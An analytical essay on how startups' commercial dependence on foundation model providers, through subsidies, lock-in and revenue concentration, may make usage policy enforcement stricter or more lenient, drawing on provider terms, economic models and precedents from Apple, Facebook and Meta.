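# How startup dependence on foundation model providers shapes usage policy enforcement

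## What do AI startups buy from model providers, and what rules come with it?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained for general use, on which developers can build many different products. Training one costs more than almost any young company can raise, so a few model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the models and sell access to them. Thousands of other companies, called application-layer customers, build their own software around these models to make products such as legal research tools, tutoring apps and customer-service bots. Some of these customers are banks or large software firms, but many are startups, which are young and usually small.

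A startup that rents access to a model accepts two sets of rules. The usage policy lists what the provider's models may and may not do for anyone. The commercial terms are the rest of the contract, which covers price, resale, permitted regions, and limits on building competing models. Enforcement is whatever the provider does about a breach, from issuing a warning to ending access. The enforcer is therefore also the startup's supplier, which earns money on every request it allows and sometimes sells a rival product.

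### One request, and who sees what

A recruiter using a startup's hiring software might upload forty CVs and ask which applicants to interview. The startup's server adds instructions, such as how to weigh experience and how to format the answer. It then sends everything to the model provider through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, along with a key that identifies the startup's account. The provider's servers check the key, run the text through automatic safeguards, feed it to the model, return the answer and add the cost to the startup's bill. The startup's software turns the answer into a ranked list for the recruiter.

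The recruiter using a hiring product may never learn whose model it runs on. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version in force since 12 November 2026, requires a public-facing chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, but its maker need not name the model. The startup sees both sides of the exchange and knows who its users are, while the provider sees inputs and outputs under a single account. Unless the startup passes on more information, the provider cannot tell which recruiter made a request or what happened to the list. Some customers limit what the provider can see further through zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep inputs and outputs after processing them.

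Several safety rules concern what happens after the answer leaves the provider's servers. For example, Anthropic lists ranking job candidates as a high-risk use. A qualified person with authority to change the ranking must review it before anyone acts on it, and applicants must be told that AI was involved. The provider cannot tell from the request whether the recruiter met either requirement.

The startup also has finer control over users than the provider does. It can block one recruiter, while the provider mostly deals with the startup's account. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer, here the startup, responsible for everything that happens under its account. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that the customer "or any User" is breaking the rules, so one abusive recruiter can put the service at risk for all the others.

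A startup can also rent the model through a cloud company, which adds a fourth party to the chain, but the same rules apply. Cornelißen (2026) points out to German product teams in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that companies using Claude (Anthropic's model) through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud are still bound by them.

### How the rules bind, and whom they protect

Anthropic's commercial terms take effect without a signature, when the customer first accepts them electronically or first uses the service, whichever comes earlier. They incorporate the usage policy by reference, so a breach of the policy is also a breach of contract: "Customer and its Users may only use the Services in compliance with these Terms". Anthropic can change the terms by posting new ones, which take effect after 30 days. The recruiter in the example has a contract with the startup, not with Anthropic. Lawyers address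 this gap with a flow-down clause, which requires a customer to impose the provider's rules on its own users.

Anthropic's contract puts most of the liability on the startup. If a third party sues Anthropic because the startup or its users broke the usage policy, the startup must defend Anthropic and pay. The contract's general cap on liability (the last twelve months' fees) does not apply to that duty. If Anthropic suspends the startup, Anthropic owes nothing for the lost business.

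Safety rules protect people outside the contract, such as job applicants, voters, and targets of fraud, while commercial terms protect the provider's business. For example, a spring 2025 copy of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* includes the commercial term "You may not use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services". Anthropic's terms likewise bar customers from building a competing product or reselling access without approval.

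The providers' documents, however, mix safety rules with commercial ones. The platform abuse section of Anthropic's usage policy bans jailbreaking (tricking a model past its guardrails) and using new accounts to get round a ban, along with unpaid bills, unauthorised resale and training other models on Claude's outputs. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, give a safety reason for a rule that looks commercial: "Training another model on OpenAI outputs can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over." This reason has some merit, since a model that has learned from a guarded one may well answer what the original would refuse. But the scope of the ban depends more on competition than on danger. It covers only models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's own, so it applies to a harmless substitute but not to a dangerous model that competes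 with nothing OpenAI sells, though other rules may cover that model.

So a reader can learn more about a rule's purpose by asking who would suffer if nobody enforced it than by reading its heading.

A provider can also cut off a startup for competitive reasons when the startup has broken no rules. Anthropic's standard terms let either party end the contract without giving a reason, though Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. Under the suspension clause, Anthropic may suspend a customer for breaching the usage policy, for breaching the ban on competing products, or because serving it would materially raise Anthropic's costs. An outsider who learns only that a startup has lost its access therefore cannot tell from the contract whether the reason was safety, money or rivalry.

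### What the policies contained in 2024, and what has changed

The fullest survey of acceptable use policies, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), is now dated. It covers the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and identifies 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy named 69 of them, OpenAI's and Cohere's 46 each, and Perplexity's 12. Misinformation and harassment came up most often, in 26 policies each, followed by child sexual abuse material, privacy and discrimination in 21 each. Only seven policies mentioned weapons. Klyman thought that more policies mentioning misinformation than child sexual abuse material was a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm.

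These counts measure wording and are a poor guide to strictness. A use counted only if a policy named it in nearly the same words as Klyman's category. All 30 policies also banned illegal content in general, which covers much of what the shorter lists leave out.

Rules protecting developers' commercial interests were almost as common as the leading safety rules. Sixteen developers barred customers from building a competing service and another six barred them from training models on the outputs, which leaves eight with no such rule. Klyman could find out very little about enforcement. Of 14 developers covered by a set of transparency reports, eight disclosed whether users could appeal and seven disclosed whether they gave reasons for a sanction. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman also observed that corporate users may negotiate more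 permissive licences but individuals cannot, and that custom contracts are not public.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. This total does not show how many startups lost access over safety, because an account can be one person's chat login or a company's API key, and Anthropic lists breaches of its usage policy, its consumer and commercial terms, and its regional restrictions together as grounds for action.

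The rules have grown with the products. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) addressed cybersecurity and agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. A larger revision followed in October 2026, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. One new section combines scattered bans on fake accounts, covert sponsorship and networks of sham news sites, whether political or commercial. If a customer connects Claude to machinery that could injure someone, a qualified person must now be able to stop it at any time. The high-risk section now names eleven areas, from credit and housing to employment and immigration status, compared with seven broad categories in 2025. Cornelißen advises product teams not to take much comfort from the word "clarification", since a client or a company's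 own lawyers can now hold them to rules stated explicitly in the text.

Some changes loosened the rules. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new wording and found that Anthropic had dropped the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and no longer counted automatically published content as high-risk. The rule that drew the headlines, against sustained and needless cruelty towards the models, will hardly affect startups. Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the rule applies only in extreme cases.

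Rijo also draws attention to the enforcement sentence, which began "If we learn that you have violated our Usage Policy" in the 2025 version and now begins "If we suspect that you may have violated" it. The new wording, read alone, sets a much lower bar, but it changes less for companies that build on the API because Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) already allowed suspension on reasonable belief nearly three years earlier. The contract's terms for the startup's users have changed since 2024. The earlier text called for the customer to make "reasonable efforts" to keep them within the policy, while the current text allows them to use the service only in compliance with it.

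OpenAI moved in a similar direction in the autumn of 2026. Its revised policies include the passage on training and also require prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and for any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. A startup that runs a feature of its own product on a model does not need that approval.

Both companies' public policies now also allow exceptions. OpenAI may exempt specific partners from some restrictions case by case, after considering the partner, the use and the safeguards. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the contract's safeguards adequate. In 2024, Klyman could only suppose that developers made private arrangements of this sort, with weapons manufacturers for instance. The companies now say publicly that they may make such arrangements, but their policies still don't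 show what any particular one allows.

### The steps of enforcement

Most refusals that a startup's users meet are not enforcement. Automatic safeguards block a request, the model declines, and nothing further follows; Anthropic states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Enforcement begins when the provider turns to the account. No provider publishes the whole sequence in one place, but put together from several of their documents it runs like this:

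1. Warning. The provider tells the customer that something looks wrong. Anthropic added this step to the responses listed in its usage policy only in the October 2026 revision.
2. Demand for a fix. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) provided for asking a developer to make "necessary changes" to a product. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, in a 2025 copy, authorised staff may look at flagged prompts and ask the customer for clarification.
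3. Reduced access. The provider throttles the account, so that it can send fewer requests, or limits what it can use.
4. Suspension. Access stops, in principle for a time. Anthropic undertakes to make reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore service once the customer has cured the problem.
5. Termination. The contract ends. For a material breach, Anthropic must describe the breach and allow 30 days to cure it.
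6. Appeal. OpenAI invites users to appeal against mistakes. A business customer of Anthropic can send a formal dispute notice and, if 45 days of talks settle nothing, go to arbitration.

A provider does not have to take these steps in order, because the texts almost always use "may", and in a serious case it can suspend an account immediately. The 30 days to cure a breach also offer less protection than they seem to, since Anthropic can suspend the account on reasonable belief during that period. Suspension is probably the sanction that matters most to a startup whose product stops working without the model, and an arbitration that cannot begin for 45 days is a slow remedy for it.

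In its early years, OpenAI reviewed applications before they went live. According to its changelog, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register applications, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring. A startup that failed the old review lost only a planned product. Now the provider usually finds the problem after the product has paying users, when both the provider and the startup have something to lose.

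### Three kinds of dependence

Subsidised access is model use priced below its usual rate or below cost, through free credits, discounts or flat-rate subscriptions. It lets a startup launch before it has revenue, but a founder who sets prices based on cheap model use keeps that margin only as long as the discount lasts. Anthropic's terms provide for credits, under separate conditions, and allow Anthropic to change its published prices with 30 days' notice.

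Lock-in is the difficulty a customer faces in moving its product to another provider. The new provider's prices are the smallest part of that difficulty. Instructions tuned to one model may work badly on another, so the startup has to rewrite and retest them, and its own clients may have approved only one supplier. The usual defence is multi-homing, which means running one product on several providers' models so that any of them can be replaced. Multi-homing also creates a safety problem because it makes displacement easy, meaning that a product sanctioned by one provider can continue to cause harm using another provider's model.

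Subsidised access and lock-in both make a startup dependent on its provider, which gives it reason to obey whichever rules the provider chooses to enforce, or at least to avoid disputes over them.

Providers also depend on their customers for revenue. This dependence is usually measured by revenue concentration, the share of a provider's revenue that comes from its few largest customers. Anthropic's standard terms leave it rather exposed to losing that revenue, because a customer can end the contract for convenience as soon as it gives notice, while Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. This hardly matters when a startup spends a few hundred dollars a month. But when a customer spends enough to affect the provider's quarterly results, suspending it for breaching the usage policy may cost the provider more than anyone else, and the provider knows this when it decides how to respond.

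This raises a worry about selective enforcement, which means treating similar breaches differently depending on who committed them. A negotiated exception is different, because a partner with written permission to do what others may not do has broken no rule, and the permission may come with safeguards that the standard contract lacks. But because the custom contracts are private, outsiders may not be able to tell which of the two they are seeing when one company loses access for a certain use and another keeps it.

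A company can be dependent in all of these ways at once. If a startup begins on free credits, builds everything around one model and then becomes one of its provider's largest accounts, neither side can easily end the relationship.

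## Should dependence make a provider stricter or more lenient?

Dependence can make a provider stricter or more lenient, because the provider has little to lose by confronting a startup that depends on it but a lot to lose by confronting a customer it depends on. Simple arithmetic shows which quantities determine the direction.

### A provider that only counts costs

Suppose a provider learns that a customer's product breaches its usage policy, and suppose the provider cares only about money. If it ignores the breach, there is a chance, q, that the breach rebounds on it through a scandal, a lawsuit or a regulator, at a cost of H. Its expected loss is then qH. If it demands a fix, it pays C to review the case. The customer complies and stays with probability r, or else leaves and takes its future profit, M, with it. So the provider demands a fix when

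qH > (1 − r)M + C

This inequality is only an illustration, and the table's figures are hypothetical. The inequality assumes that a demand ends the provider's risk completely, because the customer either stops the breach or goes elsewhere.

| Customer | Risk if ignored (qH) | Future profit (M) | Chance it complies and stays (r) | Expected cost of a demand | Provider's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
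| Small startup | $20,000 | $50,000 | 0.9 | $10,000 | Demands a fix |
| Large customer that can leave | $5 million | $100 million | 0.6 | $40 million plus review | Ignores the breach |
| The same customer, locked in | $5 million | $100 million | 0.97 | $3 million plus review | Demands a fix |

Confronting the startup has an expected cost of $10,000, made up of a 10% chance of losing $50,000 and $5,000 for the review. That is half the $20,000 the provider expects to lose by doing nothing. The large customer's breach has an expected cost 250 times as high, or $5 million, but the provider leaves it alone because confronting the customer carries a 40% chance of losing $100 million. The breach is the same in the last two rows, but if the customer would find it very hard to move, the provider confronts it, provided the review costs less than $2 million.

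Leaving aside the cost of review, the provider won't make a demand of the large customer if it thinks there is more than a one in twenty chance that the customer would leave over it. Customers usually adopt multi-homing for reliability and price, but it may also make providers more tolerant of them.

However, leniency depends on the risk per dollar of future profit, not on size alone. That risk is 40 cents for the startup and 5 cents for the large customer. If it were also 40 cents for the large customer, qH would be $40 million and the provider would be close to indifferent.

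The cost of review matters most for the smallest accounts. Suppose an account is worth $500 in future profit and its breach exposes the provider to $2,000 of expected loss. A $5,000 review would not be worthwhile, even if the owner were certain to comply. An automatic ban costs the provider at most $500, so it is the cheapest response even if half the accounts it flags are innocent. A provider that considers only costs would therefore ban its smallest customers without discussion, negotiate with mid-sized ones, and be patient with large ones that could leave.

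Even a locked-in startup may fail to comply, though. If the forbidden use is its whole product, it cannot comply and stay in business, so r is close to zero however hard it would be to switch providers. With r at zero, confronting the small startup in the table would cost the provider $55,000, so the provider would leave it alone. On this arithmetic, a provider is more lenient towards a company whose whole business depends on a breach than towards one whose breach is a small part of its business. A provider that also cared about harm to people outside the contract would add that harm to the left-hand side, which would make it stricter in every case.

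### Subsidies, rival products and displacement

A subsidy lowers the profit a provider makes from a customer now but may raise the profit it makes later, and M has to include both. Suppose a startup's free credits cost the provider $30,000, and the startup will bring in $80,000 of profit afterwards if it stays. If it is sure to stay, M is $50,000. If only one in four such startups stays, M is minus $10,000, and the provider saves money by losing the account. Once the startup has spent the credits, the provider can no longer avoid that cost, so M rises to $20,000 at the same one-in-four odds. The provider might therefore be strict with the startup in its first month and tolerant a year later.

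In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out when a low early price is profitable. In their two-period game, a provider sets a fee and decides how much technical material to publish. A customer builds a product on the provider's AI model, and a rival provider appears in the second period. Experience with the first provider's AI model makes staying cheaper for the customer, while the published material makes leaving cheaper. The customer stays if the first effect is at least as large as the second. If experience builds up fast enough, the provider does best to start with a low fee. If it builds up slowly, the provider charges a high fee and lets the customer leave.

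In Xu and colleagues' equilibrium, the fee is low in the second period too, so the provider gains by keeping the customer. A customer that can take its experience to a rival is harder to keep. Xu and colleagues leave out the cost of serving customers, so the low fee does not necessarily mean a loss, and they do not discuss breaches. But their result gives a reason to think a discount can create the lock-in that later makes M worth protecting.

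The inequality also treats every departure as a loss. A provider that sells a rival product may win some of the departing customer's users, and that gain, G, must be subtracted from M. If the large customer in the table can leave and G is $90 million, the provider risks only $10 million by making a demand. The expected cost falls to $4 million, and the provider confronts the customer. If G is $120 million, the provider profits from the departure even when the breach carries no risk, so its best move is to demand something the customer will refuse, which would look like strict safety enforcement. The main restraint on the provider is that its other customers may notice and start preparing to leave as well.

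A customer that leaves may continue the harmful use with another provider, so the public can still be at risk after the original provider no longer is. Suppose nine out of ten departing customers do this. If a demand makes the large customer that can leave do so 40% of the time, the harm continues in 36% of cases. For the locked-in customer, the figure is under 3%. The provider's own risk falls to zero in both cases, so it can count the demand as a complete success.

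Displacement also gives providers an argument for leniency. A provider can still monitor and persuade a customer that stays, while one that leaves may move to a provider with weaker safeguards. This argument has some force if another provider would take the product and the first one uses the extra time to get it changed. But it applies to almost any customer of almost any provider, and if all providers accepted it, none of them would enforce anything. Moving is also hard enough that some harmful products will be delayed for weeks or abandoned even when another provider is willing to host them. And because the provider making the argument keeps the revenue, it should be able to name the change it is waiting for and a date.

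### Platforms that gain by not looking

The inequality applies to a breach the provider already knows about. A provider that expects to tolerate any breach it finds has no financial reason to look for one.

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about online platforms. In its model, a platform connects firms with users and charges the firms a fixed price per interaction. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction than safe ones, but the damage they do outweighs the gain. The platform can pay for audits that detect and block some of the harmful firms. If the firms are too poor to pay for much of the damage and the platform is not liable for it, the platform keeps the harmful firms and does no auditing. Blocking a firm means giving up its fees, so the platform gains from blocking only when it expects to lose more than those fees in damages.

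Some hypothetical numbers in their formulas illustrate this. A harmful firm gains $12 per interaction and a safe one $10. The harmful firm injures someone 30% of the time and the safe one 10%, each injury costs $50, and one firm in five is harmful. Each interaction with a harmful firm then produces an expected net loss of $3, the $12 gain minus $15 in expected injury costs. If victims can recover nothing from the platform and less than about $18 of the $50 from the firm, the platform earns most by admitting every firm. Above that level, it earns more by setting a price that safe firms will pay but harmful ones will not, because harmful firms expect to pay more in damages.

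Many startups resemble the poorer firms because they could not pay for a serious harm. A startup's contractual promise to cover claims against its provider is worth no more than the startup's assets.

Hua and Spier find that a platform has more reason to police itself when users choose whether to buy, because buyers pay less if they expect dangerous sellers. This pressure is weaker when someone else bears the harm or when buyers cannot see how hard the platform works to find those sellers. Both problems arise with the hiring software described earlier, since applicants bear the harm and the recruiter may not know who the provider is. Spier (2023) found that competition on safety can make liability unnecessary when users see two platforms as close substitutes and a higher price would drive the harmful firms away. But startups' users put little pressure on providers to compete this way, because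 a recruiter, for example, chooses a hiring product rather than a provider.

Several assumptions behind these results may not hold for AI providers. Every firm in the model is too small to bargain, so the results do not cover a customer that brings in a tenth of the provider's revenue. The platform publicly commits to a level of auditing, whereas AI providers disclose little about theirs. The model also assumes that the platform never blocks a safe firm by mistake. When Hua and Spier relax that assumption, the platform audits less because mistakes reduce its revenue. Finally, the platform cannot charge a firm more after detecting that it is harmful. If it could, it would have more reason to keep the firm, which is a concern where providers negotiate prices privately.

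The model differs most from the startup case in where a blocked firm and its users can go. In Hua and Spier's basic game, a blocked firm has no alternative. They also consider two competing platforms, where firms can join both but each user joins only one, so a platform that blocks a firm still protects its own users. A startup's users, however, belong to the startup and go with it when it changes provider.

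### Who does the safety work?

Providers can also respond to dependence by changing how much they invest in the AI model's safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a setting in which a provider invests in safety first, and a customer that adapts its AI model then adds to that investment. The two share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product, and a regulator may set minimum safety levels. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari prove that a weak minimum for the customer alone can make the product less safe than having no rule.

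In the model's simplest case, both companies have the same costs. With an even revenue split and no rule, each contributes 0.25 units of safety and the product reaches 0.5. If the regulator requires the customer to deliver 0.49, the provider can contribute nothing, because the customer would rather do all the work than abandon the product. The provider's payoff rises from 0.19 to 0.25, the customer's drops from 0.19 to almost nothing, and the product ends up slightly less safe. If the regulator instead sets minimums of 0.5 for the provider's part and 1 for the finished product, safety is double what it is with no rule and both companies earn more, because neither can cut its own contribution and rely on the other's.

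A usage policy also sets a minimum for the customer, but here the provider writes it. A provider could therefore publish demanding rules for startups and spend less on its own safeguards. It is doubtful how far the game's result applies to usage policies, however. Penalties in the game are certain, while a real provider can choose not to enforce its policy, and a startup that expects this will not do the extra work. Either company in the game can also supply safety in place of the other, but in reality a startup cannot retrain a rented AI model, and the provider cannot check that a recruiter reviewed a ranking. And the game rules out switching to another provider, because both companies get nothing if either walks away.

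The backfiring also depends on how the game represents costs and competition. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider and several competing customers, and finds that a minimum for customers never reduces the provider's investment, although a very strict one may make adoption unprofitable. The customers bear the cost of accidents, so a safer AI model is worth more to them and the provider can charge more for it. The provider captures only part of that value, so it may invest less than the customers would collectively be willing to pay for.

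The provider in Tsoy's game also invests more when it has more customers, because a single improvement serves all of them. So a provider with thousands of dependent startups may have good reason to make its model safer without having any reason to discipline a particular startup. Tsoy assumes identical customers and perfectly enforced regulation. The game excludes catastrophic risks, so the results apply best to ordinary failures such as bad advice or offensive answers.

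*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) presents an earlier game that helps explain why a customer's ability to leave matters so much. A provider and the companies that adapt its AI model bargain over revenue before either side invests. Companies with much higher costs than the provider can still get a share, because they can refuse the deal. If there is only one such company and it refuses, nobody makes the product. The game has a single provider and covers performance, not safety. With rival providers, a customer that refuses one deal can turn to another provider, which strengthens its bargaining position. But a provider with thousands of customers loses little when a small one leaves, so in practice this bargaining power belongs mostly to large customers.

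### Do large clients get an easier ride from auditors?

Accounting firms have a similar problem, since the companies whose accounts they check also pay their fees. An auditor may even bid below cost for the first year and count on later fees to make up the loss, much as a provider hands out credits. Arruñada (2000) argues in *Audit Quality* that the key private incentive for good auditing is fee income spread over many clients. Such an auditor can afford to lose any one of them. This is the argument for worrying about revenue concentration, and it matches the second row of the table.

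But *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found the opposite of what the table suggests. Among companies in possible financial distress, auditors were more likely to give larger clients a going-concern report, a public warning that the company may not survive. In a more general sample, larger clients' accounts also contained fewer of the adjustments that managers can use to make profits look better. The study attributes these results to auditors protecting their reputations. In the inequality, H grows with client size, perhaps fast enough to outweigh the growth in M.

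Something similar could happen with AI, since a scandal at a product with fifty million users would damage its provider more than one at a product with five hundred. But a provider's leniency is harder to discover than an auditor's. An auditor signs a public report, so if a large client collapses, everyone can see who approved its accounts. A provider that tolerates a breach usually leaves no document to find, which keeps q low. The audit result is therefore most likely to hold for well-known products whose provider is public knowledge, and least likely for business software that does not name its AI model.

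### Predictions that evidence could contradict

If the arithmetic is roughly right, subsidised access should make providers quicker to act on breaches that cost them money than on breaches that endanger other people. Reselling a flat-rate subscription is enough to push M below zero, so stopping it pays even when it puts nobody else at risk. Providers should also stop caring about heavy use once the customer pays full price. Evidence that they sanction safety breaches on discounted accounts as quickly as costly ones, or police heavy use as hard at full price as at a discount, would count against these predictions.

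Lock-in should lead providers to demand fixes more often from customers who would struggle to move, and lead those customers to comply more often. Enforcement should soften when a rival releases an AI model that customers can easily switch to. If providers confront customers who use several providers just as often as locked-in customers over similar breaches, then r matters less than the inequality implies. Cases where a provider uses its hold over customers to raise prices but ignores their breaches would refute the more hopeful idea that lock-in makes products safer, but not the arithmetic, which allows for such cases when qH is small.

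A provider can be expected to be more lenient with a customer that brings in a large share of its revenue and could leave. For breaches of similar seriousness, that customer would get more warnings, more time or a private exception, while the smallest accounts would get automatic bans. The audit study suggests the opposite, that providers are stricter with large customers whose failures would make news. Comparing famous and obscure customers of about the same size would help to separate the two effects, because concern for reputation should make providers stricter only with the famous ones.

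## How did app stores, social platforms and cloud companies treat the businesses that depended on them?

App stores, social platforms and cloud companies wrote rules for the businesses that depended on them, but they also earned money from some that broke those rules. They had to decide whether to enforce the rules against those businesses long before AI providers faced the same choice. Lawsuits, regulators and leaks have since exposed some of their decisions. The best evidence that revenue made a platform more lenient comes from Facebook and its parent company, Meta. Apple, Amazon and Microsoft acted against well-known customers, but mostly after news coverage had made the problem hard to ignore.

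### Apple's warnings, short bans and special terms

In 2015, companies had to go through Apple's App Store to get their apps onto ordinary people's iPhones. Apple's privacy guidelines barred apps from identifying a phone after its owner had deleted them. According to BGR's *The Inside Story Of Why Tim Cook Almost Kicked Uber*, Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, told his engineers in late 2014 to find a way to do so anyway. Uber also hid the practice from Apple's engineers for months, according to the original New York Times account quoted in The Loop's *Tim Cook threatened to kick Uber out of the App Store* (2017). After Apple found out, its chief executive, Tim Cook, summoned Kalanick in early 2015 and told him to stop or lose Uber's place in the store, and Kalanick gave in.

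At the time, investors valued Uber at about $40 billion. Apple's published guidelines warned that it would remove the apps of developers who tried to trick its reviewers and expel them from its developer programme. Apple met with Uber instead, and the public did not learn of the meeting for two years. When the story broke, Uber denied tracking people who had deleted the app. *Uber Denies Tracking Users Who Have Deleted the Ride-Hailing App* (Lui, 2017) reports that the company explained the technique as a defence against fraud in places such as China, where drivers requested rides to earn bonuses. This evidence comes from a newspaper's account of a private conversation, and its dates are too imprecise to show how long Apple waited to act once it knew.

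Uber was locked in because it had no other good way to reach iPhone users, so Apple could be almost certain that it would comply. Apple also took no commission on Uber rides, so it had little direct revenue to lose, though the iPhone would have been slightly less attractive without Uber.

Apple acted faster and more publicly against Facebook and Google in January 2019. Apple gives companies enterprise certificates to install in-house apps on their employees' phones without App Store review. Since 2016, Facebook had used its certificate to give a research app to the public, including teenagers, and paid users up to $20 a month for access to their phone activity. Josh Constine of TechCrunch revealed this on 29 January, and Apple revoked the certificate the next day. Facebook's employees could no longer use their internal apps, including test versions of Facebook's products. Google voluntarily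 withdrew a similar research app, but Apple revoked Google's certificate as well. Both companies had working certificates again by the end of 31 January.

Apple confirmed that it had revoked Facebook's certificate over this breach, so the evidence is firmer than in Uber's case. The punishment lasted less than two days, for a breach that had gone on for about three years. Facebook's main apps stayed in the App Store throughout, so the ban inconvenienced the company without affecting its billions of users. Apple could therefore confront one of its most important developers at little risk to itself. The earlier arithmetic included only two options for a provider, ignoring a breach or demanding a fix. A provider that can impose a narrow sanction like this one risks less by confronting a developer than that arithmetic implies.

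Apple acted even faster when a large developer broke a commercial rule. On 13 August 2020, Epic Games added its own payment system to the game Fortnite, bypassing Apple's 30% commission, and Apple removed the game within hours. Fortnite had already earned Apple more than $100 million, according to later trial testimony. This fits the prediction that platforms act faster on breaches that cost them money than on breaches that harm other people. But the two developers also behaved differently. Epic broke the rule openly, with a lawsuit ready, and refused to back down, while Uber hid its breach and then agreed to stop.

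Exhibits from the Epic litigation also showed that Apple gave some large developers special terms. In a 2018 email, an Apple employee described the video service Hulu as one of a set of "whitelisted" developers with access to a tool for cancelling and refunding subscriptions. That year Netflix was testing what would happen if it stopped selling subscriptions through the App Store, and Apple's staff discussed by email what they could offer it to stay and whether to punish it for the test. Because these documents come from Apple's own files, they are strong evidence that Apple bargained over commercial terms with companies that could take revenue elsewhere. They don't establish that Apple overlooked those companies' safety breaches.

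### Facebook's penalties depended on what a developer was worth

Facebook's rules for outside apps protected the personal data it shared with them. For example, developers could not sell the data or transfer it to advertising networks. But Facebook generally did not vet developers first. They ticked a box to accept the rules, so the protection depended almost entirely on how Facebook responded when developers broke them.

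The US government accused Facebook of letting money influence how it enforced its rules against developers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleged that the severity and speed of Facebook's penalties depended partly on the financial benefit it expected from the developer, such as through a commercial partnership. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that had investigated the company, wrote in its majority statement (2019) that Facebook had allowed "financial considerations to affect decisions" about enforcement against outside users of data. In its press release, the FTC also said that Facebook had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules.

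This is close to a direct accusation of selective enforcement, but it is limited as evidence. Facebook settled for $5 billion without admitting the allegations, so no court tested them. In the passage on penalties, the Department of Justice named no developers and compared no similar breaches. It alleged that a developer's value affected the penalty, but did not specify whether valuable developers typically got an extra week or complete immunity.

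The complaint's best-known number is a $250,000 threshold for mobile advertising spending that Facebook considered using in 2013. Facebook would ask developers who spent more whether they still needed the data they were receiving, and would end access for those who spent less without asking. The threshold concerned access to data, and the developers affected had not necessarily broken a rule. It therefore supports the allegation about penalties only indirectly, by showing that Facebook was willing to sort developers by how much they spent.

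Facebook also made private exceptions. In April 2014 it announced that apps could no longer collect data about a user's friends, and it gave existing apps a year to adjust. It then quietly let more than two dozen developers continue past the deadline, some until June 2018. This was not selective enforcement in the strict sense, because the developers had permission. But Facebook had told the public that the practice was over, and the friends whose data it shared had no way of knowing otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic at least now state publicly that they may make exceptions.

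A 2012 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to hire an independent assessor to examine its privacy programme every two years, but these assessments did not prevent any of this. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Facebook never told the assessor that its penalties varied with a developer's value. Facebook's records were also too poor to establish where most of the data had gone. A Facebook vice-president told the Wall Street Journal that the company had emphasised growth for many years and began to take enforcement seriously only after March 2018. That month, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users through an app.

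### Meta set a budget for enforcement

Meta's dealings with advertisers are documented in much more detail. In late 2025, Reuters published a series based on internal Meta documents that its reporters had obtained. The full series is on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* page. In late 2024, Meta estimated that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements that its rules ban, such as those for scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected figure.

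Meta's staff compared fines with revenue in almost the same way as the previous section. They expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements, but calculated that the legally riskiest of these earned $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. According to one document, Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was company policy.

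In February 2025, Meta's managers barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of that year. This limit included revenue lost from legitimate advertisements blocked by mistake as well as from scams. If banned advertisements still made up 10% of revenue, they would have brought in around $9 billion in those six months, about 67 times the limit.

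The limit was looser than that ratio suggests. Meta sells advertising space by auction, so when it removes a scam advertisement, the next bidder usually takes the space and Meta loses only the difference in price. Meta also aimed to cut the share of revenue from banned advertisements to 7.3% by the end of 2025, which would have been hard under a rigid limit. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails", so staff at least had reason to treat it as one.

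According to the documents, Meta also treated large advertisers more leniently than small ones. It would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down.

Meta gave further protection to Chinese advertisers, who accounted for over a tenth of its revenue. It sells most of its advertising in China through eleven large agencies, which recruit smaller agencies, which recruit advertisers. When Meta's automated systems flagged an advertisement from one of the large agencies' accounts, the advertisement kept running until a person reviewed it. The review could take days and sometimes never happened. Meta's staff recognised that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach their victims.

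In May 2025 Meta staff examined 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking advertisements in the previous month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with this protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled them, and a colleague said it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only a group of accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, and wanted to check first that the advertising growth staff did not object. The team expected the advertisers to return to Meta through other accounts, which would let Meta keep the revenue.

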